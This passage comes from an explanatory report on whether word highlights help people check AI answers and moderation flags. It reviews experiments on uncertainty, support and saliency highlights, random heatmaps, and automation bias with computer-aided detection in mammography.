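p × (accuracy on correct answers) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on wrong answers).

Highlights add 5.66 points on correct answers and cost 17.38 points on wrong ones, so they raise overall accuracy only if

5.66p > 17.38(1 − p), which means p > 17.38 ÷ 23.04, or about 75%.

In the experiment p was 50%, and the formula gives an overall accuracy of 75.5% without highlights and 69.7% with them. Nguyen and colleagues object to averaging the results this way, because real models are right much more often than half the time. They used the same formula to predict that highlights would improve people's accuracy at checking answers by an average of 3.3 points across 17 standard test sets. On SpartQA, a set of spatial puzzles that the models often got wrong, they predicted a loss of about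 2 points.

Those estimates assume that students would do as well on all 17 test sets as they did on the two in the experiment. The estimates for highlighted answers also include a gain unrelated to readers, because making a model tag its facts made its answers slightly more accurate.

The reply is fair but leaves out the option of not checking at all. The table applies the formula to AIs of different quality and adds a person who accepts every answer without reading it.

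| AI answers that are correct | Checked without highlights | Checked with highlights | All accepted unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 50% |
| 80% | 77.5% | 78.6% | 80% |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 90% |
| 95% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 95% |

Checking with highlights is the most accurate option only when the AI is right between about 75% and 78% of the time. Above that range, accepting every answer is more accurate. Highlights still raise a checker's accuracy there, but mainly by leading the checker to accept more answers.

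Nobody would pay for checks in order to score below an unread pile of answers. People check because some mistakes are expensive. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much damage as rejecting a correct one, highlights pay off only when

p > 17.38k ÷ (17.38k + 5.66).

The AI has to be right 86% of the time for k = 2 and 94% of the time for k = 5. If the same changes appeared in a queue where 80% of flags are correct, highlights would raise moderators' accuracy by about one percentage point, but would also raise the share of false flags they upheld from 28% to 45%. A company worried about wrongful bans would probably not want that tradeoff.

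Nguyen and colleagues warn that highlights can create a false sense of reliability, and advise people to use them for inspection and not as proof. But their students had been asked to use them this way.

### Red for doubt, and more agreement

Support highlights are meant to reassure, so it is not too surprising that people accepted more answers. Uncertainty highlights ought to do the opposite. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested them on 192 adults in the United States, almost all graduates and none with a medical job. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four and wrong on four. Participants could follow links in the AI's answer or search the web before choosing.

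Four groups of 48 people read the same AI answers. The first group saw no information about uncertainty, and the second saw a single percentage for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the argument, with a percentage for the main claim and for each point for or against it. The fourth saw individual words highlighted in red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability, and could set a threshold to hide the fainter highlights.

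| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

People who saw words marked in red agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no colour, even though the red was meant to signal doubt. Neither accuracy nor time differed significantly between the groups.

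Agreement with the AI rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when its answers were correct and from 51.7% to 57.3% when they were wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect depended on whether the AI was right. Because half the answers were wrong, the accuracy lost from the second increase roughly cancelled out the accuracy gained from the first. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same increases would have raised overall accuracy by almost five percentage points.

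The size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate breakdown in the paper, people agreed with wrong answers 47.2% of the time when no uncertainty was shown and 58.3% of the time with red words, a gap twice as large. The study also compared three displays with the baseline on about ten measures, so one or two significant results could be chance. The study is stronger evidence that word-level colour failed to make people more careful than that it made them less careful.

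Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking doubtful words increased agreement by reassuring readers about the rest of the answer. If only a few words are red, a reader may conclude that the others have passed some kind of test. People in the toxicity experiment by Carton and colleagues also seem to have taken the absence of red as a sign of safety. However, Villavicencio and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their participants disagreed about the colours. Some described them as a guide to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise".

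The diagram, by contrast, left agreement almost unchanged, but people who saw it searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty information. They may have felt that reading about the AI's uncertainty was a form of checking. Searching less would have been a sensible way to save time if the diagram had been a good guide to the AI's mistakes, but their accuracy was no better than anyone else's.

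Checking didn't always help either. One participant who reported carefully verifying everything by web search and being very confident got half the answers right, no better than guessing. Villavicencio and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have been too hard for any display to improve accuracy, and that they deliberately used the model's raw probabilities without correcting its overconfidence.

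### Red numbers that were worth looking up

Uncertainty highlights worked much better in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). Participants played the owner of a delivery business and chose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. An initial experiment with 90 people showed the need for some kind of warning. People using an AI search tool took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using an ordinary search engine. But on a comparison where the AI tended to give the wrong cargo space, only 47% of the AI users chose the right car, compared with 93% of the search engine users.

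In the next experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool to make three such choices. One group saw plain text. For another, numbers to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less were red. The last group saw those red numbers and also green on the more probable ones. The AI was usually right on the first two choices, and all three groups did well. On the third, its first answer was often wrong:

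| What people saw | Chose the right car when the AI tended to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red on doubtful numbers | 53% |
| Red on doubtful numbers, green on the rest | 58% |

Both improvements were statistically significant. People shown plain text did worse than a coin toss because the AI's figures pointed to the wrong car.

The highlights worked by making people ask again. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at participants whose first query asked for the whole comparison at once. On the third choice, where the AI was wrong, 15 of 31 participants with highlights followed up with another useful query, compared with 2 of 19 without. On the second choice, where the AI was right, only 5 of 24 with highlights did so. So people checked more when there was an error to find, as a company would want moderators to do, rather than just becoming more suspicious in general.

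The researchers had set up the task so that this would help. They gave the model the true measurements before every query except the first one on the third choice. Its mistakes therefore tended to be red, and anyone who asked again got the right numbers. In ordinary use, an AI may repeat a mistake when someone asks again, or make it with high confidence the first time. The researchers acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), that it is technically hard to produce confidence signals that match how often a model is right. Even under these conditions, more than four in ten people with highlights chose the wrong car.

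### Two ways to mark the same code

In the search experiment, everyone who had highlights saw the same doubtful numbers in red, so it can't show whether the choice of marks mattered. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) varied only the marks. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each fixed three short pieces of code written by Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. They had up to ten minutes for each piece and could test their code at any time.

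Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that a programmer would probably have to change. To find the tokens likely to need changing, the researchers asked six other programmers to repair each piece of code and highlighted whatever at least four of them had edited. Both kinds of highlight covered about 200 characters in total across the three tasks.

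The two kinds of highlight marked very different places. One piece of code was meant to convert numbers to base 7 but added an unwanted "0" to every result. The edit-based highlights marked only that "0", while the probability-based ones marked ordinary words of the programming language such as "class", "if" and "return", all of them correct.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
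|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Marked tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Same tokens left unchanged when unmarked | – | 76.8% | 53.5% |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no measurable benefit over plain code. With edit-based highlights, people worked significantly faster than with probability-based ones and added significantly less code than with no highlights. They also worked faster than with plain code, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed were not significant, which isn't surprising with 30 people. The ten-minute limit probably made the time saved look smaller, since 44% of attempts with edit-based highlights reached it, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions.

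The last two rows of the table separate the effect of the colour from edits programmers would have made anyway. Even without colour, they changed nearly half of the tokens that the edit-based method would have marked, and the colour raised this to almost two thirds. Colouring improbable tokens barely changed what programmers did, so they evidently didn't follow highlights blindly. One said there were so many highlights that they became noise and could be ignored.

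Vasconcelos and colleagues describe their edit-based highlights as a best case. Six people had already repaired the code each participant was working on, so the highlights were closer to an answer key than to a prediction. The moderation equivalent would be to have six moderators review a prompt, highlight the words that decided the case for most of them, and pass it to a seventh.

Even these highlights could not mark missing code. The base-7 code also failed on one unusual input because it lacked a line, and the tests did not cover that input. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights on this task deleted the "0" and submitted code that still had the fault, as did three of ten with probability-based highlights and two of eleven with none. The highlights don't seem to have caused the oversight, but those who made it with edit-based highlights submitted their work after 6.8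 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for those without highlights. Several participants also said in interviews that they assumed unmarked code was correct.

### Whether the marks find errors and people can check them

The experiments differ in whether the highlights tended to fall on mistakes and whether people had a practical way to check the answers, and both differences seem to matter.

| Highlights | Did they fall on mistakes? | How people could check | Result |
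|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from the question (Nguyen and colleagues) | Not by design | Reread and recalculate, within two minutes | More wrong answers accepted |
| Improbable words in medical answers (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Unreliably | Search the web on a hard subject | More agreement, no gain in accuracy |
| Improbable tokens in code (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Seldom | Run the tests | No measurable benefit |
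| Tokens likely to need editing (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Mostly | Run the tests | Faster, more targeted edits |
| Doubtful numbers in search answers (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Mostly, by arrangement | Ask again | Twice as many right choices when the AI erred |

The evidence that highlights must fall on mistakes to help is stronger than the evidence that checking matters, because the programming experiment changed only the highlights. Highlights on improbable tokens did not help there, even though participants could run tests. No experiment in this section varied only how easily people could check the highlights. The evidence that checking matters comes from comparing studies whose tasks and participants also differed, and from the maze experiments described earlier.

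*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its tool groups and ranks doubtful passages in a long AI answer, and gives each one an explanation and suggested actions. In a study, 18 people used both this tool and one that showed only confidence cues. They checked answers more efficiently and reported a lower workload with the fuller tool. But that tool also changed which passages were marked and in what order, so the benefit may not have come from the explanations and suggestions.

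For an earlier part of the project, Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to highlight anything they doubted in AI-written texts. Some doubts were not about any single word. One participant noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 and later as first detected in 1968. Either date could be right, and the problem appears only when someone reads them together. The message about the daughter who walks home past the canal is hard to highlight for a similar reason.

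Codex and the GPT-3 model behind the car searches are years out of date, and methods for finding doubtful passages have improved since. Many newer methods have the model answer the same question several times and treat a claim as doubtful if it changes between answers, rather than relying on the probability of a single word. *SpanUQ* (2026) compared scores of this kind with human checks of 2,000 passages from answers by Qwen3-14B, an open model. Of the 291 passages with high uncertainty scores, 77.7% were factually wrong, compared with 8.6% of the rest.

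A reader could learn a lot from marks that are right more than three times out of four. But far more passages had low scores, so the 8.6% of them that were wrong add up to about 147 mistakes, compared with about 226 in the high-scoring passages. A tool that highlighted only the high scores would leave roughly four in ten mistakes unmarked. These are mostly false claims that the model makes every time it answers, which is why they look certain.

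Suspicion highlights are at a disadvantage because they aren't meant to show where the detector might be wrong. In the landlord prompt, "poisons" would be red whether a novelist or a poisoner had typed it. Moderators also have weaker ways to check. They can scroll up to look for the novel, but they can't run a test that would settle what the user intends.

A company could try to build something closer to the edit-based highlights by having moderators mark the words that convinced them to dismiss a flag. A model trained on those marks could highlight similar words in new items. On the landlord prompt, it might highlight "In my novel" and lead the moderator to check the earlier messages. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that this kind of training data omits mistakes that people never notice. If moderators regularly uphold a certain kind of false flag, the model will learn nothing from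 those cases and will not highlight the words that should have changed their minds.

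## Experiments that vary the quality of the highlights

Any tool that highlights words will sometimes highlight the wrong ones, so a company needs to know how many bad highlights its moderators can tolerate. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) varied the share of documents that had useful highlights. For each text, crowdworkers judged whether an abstract described a study of people over 60, whether it described a study of technology for online social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book.

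Other crowdworkers made the highlights by marking the passages that justified their own answers. Two researchers then rated each highlight good, suboptimal, neutral or bad, with "bad" meaning that it could lead someone to the wrong answer. Good and suboptimal highlights counted as useful. Four groups saw useful highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents. In the 33% group, for example, a page of three documents had one high-quality highlight and two low-quality ones (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019, *Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting*). A fifth group saw several people's highlights combined, and a sixth saw none. The experiment shows whether highlights misdirect readers, but it can't show whether they make a machine's flag more convincing, because nobody saw a machine's verdict.

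| | Study of older people? | Study of online social technology? | Review of a book? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy, no highlights | 67% | 67% | 94% |
| Median accuracy, all highlights useful | 78% | 67% | 94% |
| Median seconds, no highlights | 12.75 | 32.52 | 15.62 |
| Median seconds, fastest group with highlights | 12.41 (combined) | 18.51 (0% useful) | 9.45 (100% useful) |

The groups did not differ significantly on the first question, despite the 11-point lead. On the other two questions, better highlights never significantly beat plain text, while worse ones sometimes did harm. On book reviews, the 33% group was less accurate than every other group, including the one whose highlights were all useless. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that people whose highlights were never useful learned to ignore them. People who saw a mixture presumably kept looking at the highlights because some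 were useful.

Useful highlights saved a lot of time on two of the questions. They saved none on the question about older people, perhaps because workers could already scan for an age. Speed alone can be misleading, though. On the question about technology, the fastest group saw only bad highlights, and they were less accurate than the group that saw only useful ones. They were also 14 seconds faster than workers who saw no highlights, so learning to ignore the bad ones doesn't explain their speed. They may have read less, which would also explain their lower accuracy.

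For the same question, the researchers also calculated an F1 score for workers' decisions under each type of highlight. F1 combines the share of relevant abstracts that workers found with the share of their "yes" answers that were right. Without highlights, F1 was 0.717.

| Highlight on the abstract | 0% group | 33% group | 66% group | 100% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | – | 0.731 | 0.725 | 0.744 |
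| Suboptimal | – | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.710 |
| Neutral | 0.700 | 0.685 | 0.681 | – |
| Bad | 0.333 | 0.178 | 0.551 | – |

Misleading highlights hurt performance far more than irrelevant ones. Some of the gap may come from the abstracts, because those with bad highlights may have been harder, and F1 also drops when few abstracts in a set are relevant. In the two mixed groups, workers also did worse with suboptimal highlights than people did with plain text, even though the researchers had counted those highlights as useful.

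### Longer tasks and machine-made highlights

To make the task more demanding, Ramírez and colleagues repeated the technology question with long abstracts and useful highlights on 83% of them. When each page held six abstracts instead of three, highlights cut the median time from 23.43 to 13.09 seconds. When the task had twice as many pages, highlights cut the median time from 31.45 to 20.65 seconds. Median accuracy was 67% in every group.

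These savings of 34% to 44% are much larger than the 7.4% that tags saved Snapchat's moderators, who were reading short posts. However, the accuracy comparison may be biased against highlights. Only 23% of the workers assigned to the longer pages without highlights took the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to pages with highlights. Those who accepted the harder version may have been unusually committed.

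In a third experiment, three language models from 2018 and 2019 selected the highlights. Only 18% to 62% of these were useful, depending on the model and the question, and no model's highlights raised accuracy significantly. Even when the researchers kept only the good highlights, F1 was lower than with plain text on two of the three questions.

One of the models, Bert-QA, answered questions by selecting a passage from the abstract, even when the abstract contained no evidence. Moderation tools that always colour a fixed number of words have the same fault. Newer models would surely choose better passages.

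### What a random heatmap can reveal

Unlike these experiments, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) tested highlights accompanied by a verdict. Crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had only imagined a stay. A simple model that gives each word a weight was right 87% of the time. Its heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights in blue, darker for larger weights, without showing whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive". Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

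| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Model's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap raised accuracy only slightly when shown without the label, but by more than ten points when added to it. The shaded words may have helped people judge whether the label was right, or just made the label look more credible.

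To separate the two, Lai and Tan showed another group the label with a random heatmap, which shaded the same number of words, chosen at random. These words contain no information about the model's reasons, so if shading them makes people follow the label more often, colour alone is persuasive. People agreed with the model significantly more often with a random heatmap than with the label alone. Agreement was 73.4% with the random heatmap and 78.7% with the real one, and Lai and Tan conclude from this gap that the real one also gave people valuable information.

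But well-chosen words may just be more persuasive than random ones. If people accept a share q of the labels without regard to which are right, their expected accuracy is

0.87q + 0.13(1 − q).

With q at 78.7%, that comes to 71.2%, only 1.3 points below the accuracy of people with the real heatmap. Agreement and accuracy together imply that these people accepted about 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones. They could hardly tell the two apart, and did well mainly because the model was usually right. Lai and Tan report that the difference in acceptance between correct and wrong labels was significant with the random heatmap but not with the real one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the real highlights helped people catch mistakes, though it doesn't prove that random highlights were better.

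Comparing highlights with a random heatmap is therefore most useful when researchers report correct and wrong verdicts separately. Informative highlights should make people accept more correct verdicts and fewer wrong ones than random highlights do, while highlights that only persuade will make people accept more of both. Random highlights are an imperfect placebo because they can distract readers or look so odd that people distrust the machine. In the hate speech experiment by Carvallo and colleagues, random highlights slowed people down and did not improve accuracy.

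Other details that looked informative had a similar effect. People who read that the model was about 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, followed it more often than people who read nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that this meant the model was right "5 out of 10 times".

### Training people to use the highlights

The hotel model associated the word "Chicago" with fake reviews because people who invent a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. A reader who sees "Chicago" highlighted is unlikely to guess this, so Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried teaching people the patterns first. Some read a list of rules, some worked through ten examples with highlights, and some did both.

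After training, people who judged new reviews without help were right about 60% of the time. In a second experiment, all participants received the training. Highlights in a single colour did not significantly improve accuracy, but highlights in red for "deceptive" and green for "genuine" raised it to about 70%. Also showing the model's label did not significantly increase accuracy further.

Lai and colleagues see two-colour highlights as a way to help people while leaving the decision to them. But the model reaches its verdict by adding up word weights, so a reader can often work it out by comparing the red words with the green ones. The gain may come from following the model, as it mostly did in the earlier experiment. Moderators working through a review queue already know the model's verdict, so the experiment doesn't show how much a second colour would help them.

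The model had also classified all ten training examples correctly, so people never saw it make a mistake during practice. Moderators would need to practise on false flags as well as correct ones.

A third experiment compared highlights from the simple model with highlights from BERT, a more complex language model. BERT was more accurate (90.9% against 86.3%), but people did better with the simple model's highlights, so a company that upgrades its detector can't assume that the highlights will become more useful. For BERT, LIME highlights helped more than attention highlights, perhaps because only LIME showed whether each word made the model more or less likely to flag the text.

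Moderators might also learn how a detector behaves by seeing its highlights every day. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) found little sign of this with the same kind of hotel reviews. People saw highlights on practice reviews, then guessed the model's verdict on new ones without highlights. For a simple model, they guessed right 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had practised without highlights.

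Participants did learn something about individual words. When asked to edit a review to make the model less confident, people who had seen the word weights lowered its confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the others. For BERT, highlights on individual reviews gave no such benefit, but weights and cue words from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT did help. Moderators might therefore learn more from a list of words that a detector tends to overreact to than from highlights on thousands of separate posts.

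### How readers misread a heatmap

Readers may misjudge how much each word counted to a model, even if a heatmap shows it exactly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short reviews with words shaded at random. The crowdworkers rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

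The depth of colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But people also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, and words in long sentences as less important. They rated emotionally strong words higher than the colour justified, probably because they were partly rating how much the word mattered to them. Some people treated very pale colour as no colour, including one who wrote of a faintly coloured surname that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name".

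The effect of word length also appeared in a German experiment and in one that used integrated gradients instead of random scores. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the word-length effect. Adjusting the colours to allow for the expected misreading made ratings drift less during the session.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with sentences from Wikipedia. Strong colour on one word could make its neighbour seem more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York", and less important if they were unrelated. Whether the left or right neighbour had the effect differed between random scores and scores based on Shapley values, so there is no simple correction. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should score single words.

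In moderation, the effect of emotional words is probably the most worrying. A moderator might think an insult influenced the model more than its shade of red indicates, especially if they find the insult offensive. However, both studies asked people what they thought had influenced a model, and neither measured whether the misreadings changed a decision. Misjudging a shade could be harmless if the moderator only needs to find the right sentence.

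### Highlights made by language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the graded experiment by Ramírez and colleagues with highlights from a current language model. The closest recent studies compare highlights with no highlights, and their results differ. Students tested by Nguyen and colleagues worked faster with highlights but accepted more wrong answers. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found neither effect.

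Forty-seven trained tutors and 48 members of the public judged whether a tutor's message to a student was effective praise. GPT-4 gave a verdict that was correct 80% of the time, and in one condition it also highlighted the parts of the message it classified as meeting the standard for effective praise.

| | Tutors, verdict only | Tutors, with highlights | Public, verdict only | Public, with highlights |
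|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 70.7% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| Seconds per message | 5.88 | 11.11 | 6.87 | 12.56 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 66.0% | 65.4% | 75.5% | 79.2% |

Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance, but they nearly doubled the time people spent on these short messages. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts with highlights, so the study could have missed a modest increase in over-reliance. Written explanations did significantly increase over-reliance.

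*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar contrast with longer texts. People checked AI-generated answers against a source document. They worked faster with a search tool that picked out relevant passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. They were also fast when a language model explained whether the source supported the answer, but they relied on the explanation too much and became less accurate. Pointing to a place in the text seems safer than arguing for a verdict, although a suspicion highlight on a flagged item does a little of both.

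More convincing highlights can also be worse for accuracy. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared machine-made and human-made highlights on AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants found the human highlights more helpful but were no better at spotting wrong answers with them. The highest-scoring group saw highlights from integrated gradients, which participants rated lowest for helpfulness and trust. The groups were small, and their scores did not differ significantly. But across all participants, those who trusted the AI less tended to score higher, as one would expect when half its answers are wrong.

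### How good the highlights have to be

Ramírez and colleagues judged highlights promising for speed when 66% to 100% of documents had useful ones. There is no similar threshold for accuracy, because even highlights that were all useful brought no reliable gain. On the technology question, good highlights in the 66% group raised F1 by 0.008 over plain text, and bad ones lowered it by 0.166. At face value, one misleading highlight would cancel out about twenty good ones, though the gain is too small to make that ratio reliable. The imbalance still suggests that a tool should leave a text plain when its confidence in the highlights is low.

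The standard is harder to meet in a moderation queue, because suspicion highlights on a false flag are useful only if they expose the detector's mistake. Suppose that highlights are useful on 90% of correct flags and 25% of false ones. If 80% of flags are correct, highlights are useful on 77% of all items, which is within the promising range for speed, but most of the misleading highlights are on false flags. If only 4.5% of flags are correct, highlights are useful on 28% of items, close to the mixture that made people least accurate on the book reviews.

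## Marks on medical images, in experiments and in routine use

For more than two decades, doctors have used computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks spots on a scan or video that might be cancer. The marks are sometimes wrong, and the doctor decides what to do about them. Later tests and diagnoses usually show whether the doctor was right, whereas researchers studying moderation can only compare a moderator's decision with other people's opinions.

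The results from medical imaging apply only partly to moderation. In cancer screening, the software marks images that nobody has flagged, and nearly all the people screened are healthy. A suspicion highlight appears on an item that the detector has already flagged, so it also seems to confirm the flag.

### Cancers outside the marks

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues asked 20 professional readers which women to recall for further tests. The readers saw 60 sets of mammograms (breast X-rays) with the software's marks, and half of the sets were from women with cancer. The researchers had chosen cases so that the software was wrong on half of the cancers, either marking a different part of the image or marking nothing. Another 19 readers judged the same mammograms without the software.

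The readers with marks found significantly fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark. This is striking because the software is meant to make oversights less likely, as Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) explain in *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*. But they ran the second part of the experiment only after the first had surprised them, so the two groups may have differed in skill. More accurate software might also have produced an overall gain.

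An eye-tracking experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) suggests how marks cause such misses. The participants had no medical training and looked for targets in artificial images. Ridley reports in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* that participants who were shown marks spent much more time on the marked areas and searched the rest less completely. The marks helped them find marked targets about as much as they hindered them in finding unmarked ones.

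Wrong marks can also affect how people judge something they have already found. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when the software had marked the wrong place. The same laboratory found this effect in only some of its experiments. If the effect is real, a moderator could read a threat and still judge it harmless because it isn't highlighted.

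### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so half the cases they saw had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the session.

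Moderators may therefore overlook more of the false flags in a queue where most flags are correct than an experiment with equal numbers of correct and false flags would suggest. If most flags are false, they may overlook violations instead.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested whether marks help people notice things they have stopped expecting. The participants, who were not radiologists, were more likely to misidentify a lump when it fell outside the software's mark.

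In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), Kunar later tested whether the timing of the marks matters. Some participants saw the marks at once, some could ask for them, and some searched the image first and saw the marks afterwards. Searching first led to fewer misses overall than seeing the marks at once, with no increase in false alarms. Few people asked for the marks when they had the choice. A moderation tool could similarly show the text without highlights until the moderator had read it, but this would lose most of the time that highlights save on long prompts.

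Warnings are an easier remedy to apply. In the first experiment of *Framing the fallibility*, telling people beforehand about the drawbacks of relying on the software had no effect. A stronger warning with stronger instructions reduced over-reliance in the next two experiments, including one in which cancers were rarer. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the marks with a message beside the image, because marks capture attention and cover some of the tissue. The message's wording affected how well people detected cancers.

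### Wrong verdicts and wrong marks

Wrong suggestions can mislead experts even without marks on the image. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

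| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures compare different mammograms, not the same ones with and without advice, so harder images may explain some of the drop, but it is probably too large for them to explain all of it. The experiment shows that a verdict alone can strongly influence professionals, and moderators get a verdict with every flag, whether or not the words are highlighted.

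*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false marks on brain scans affect readers. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans, once with the AI's marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The figures were 18 and 14 for moderately experienced readers, and 19 both times for very experienced readers.

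These results don't establish that experts resist a wrong mark better than a wrong verdict because they can inspect the marked spot, although that would fit the theory of verifiability. The scans and rating scales differed, and so few readers took part that one sceptical expert could have produced much of the gap.

### Older mammography software

The older software marked so many cases that a mark was weak evidence of cancer. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, 64% of all cases had at least one mark. Readers were more likely to recall women whose mammograms were marked, whether or not the women had cancer. Among healthy women, larger marks were also associated with more recalls. The marks may not have caused all of these recalls, because radiologists may have found some of the marked areas suspicious anyway.

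*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* provides clearer evidence, because 19 radiologists read the same 120 cases with and without the software. In 31 of the cases, screening had passed the mammogram as normal, but the woman was found to have cancer before her next appointment. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of these 31 cases, but it also marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer.

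The radiologists found more cancers with the marks, and also recalled more healthy women. The table uses the measures from signal detection theory to separate these effects, and lists them alongside the results of MASAI, a recent Swedish trial of newer software. Recalling a woman counts as "yes", so a lower c means radiologists recalled women more readily.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled | d' | c |
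|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older software: without marks | 32.2% | 16.9% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Older software: with marks | 42.1% | 23.9% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| MASAI: two radiologists, no AI | 73.8% | 1.5% | 2.81 | 0.77 |
| MASAI: with AI | 80.5% | 1.5% | 3.03 | 0.66 |

The older marks left d' almost unchanged. Radiologists were no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue with them, and could have found about as many extra cancers by recalling more women. d' is low in both rows because the cancers were chosen from those that someone had already missed, so only the change within each pair is informative.

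Results in ordinary clinics were no better. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) compared American clinics before and after they adopted such software. The share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by almost a fifth. The share of cancers found rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Radiologists might have needed more time to learn which marks to ignore.

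Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) looked at later years and digital images in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and cleared almost the same share of healthy women either way. The software was no longer new by then, so unfamiliarity is not a convincing explanation for the lack of improvement.

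### A newer system in Swedish screening

MASAI, a trial of modern AI with about 106,000 women, had much better results. Half of the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

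*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The final results also cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

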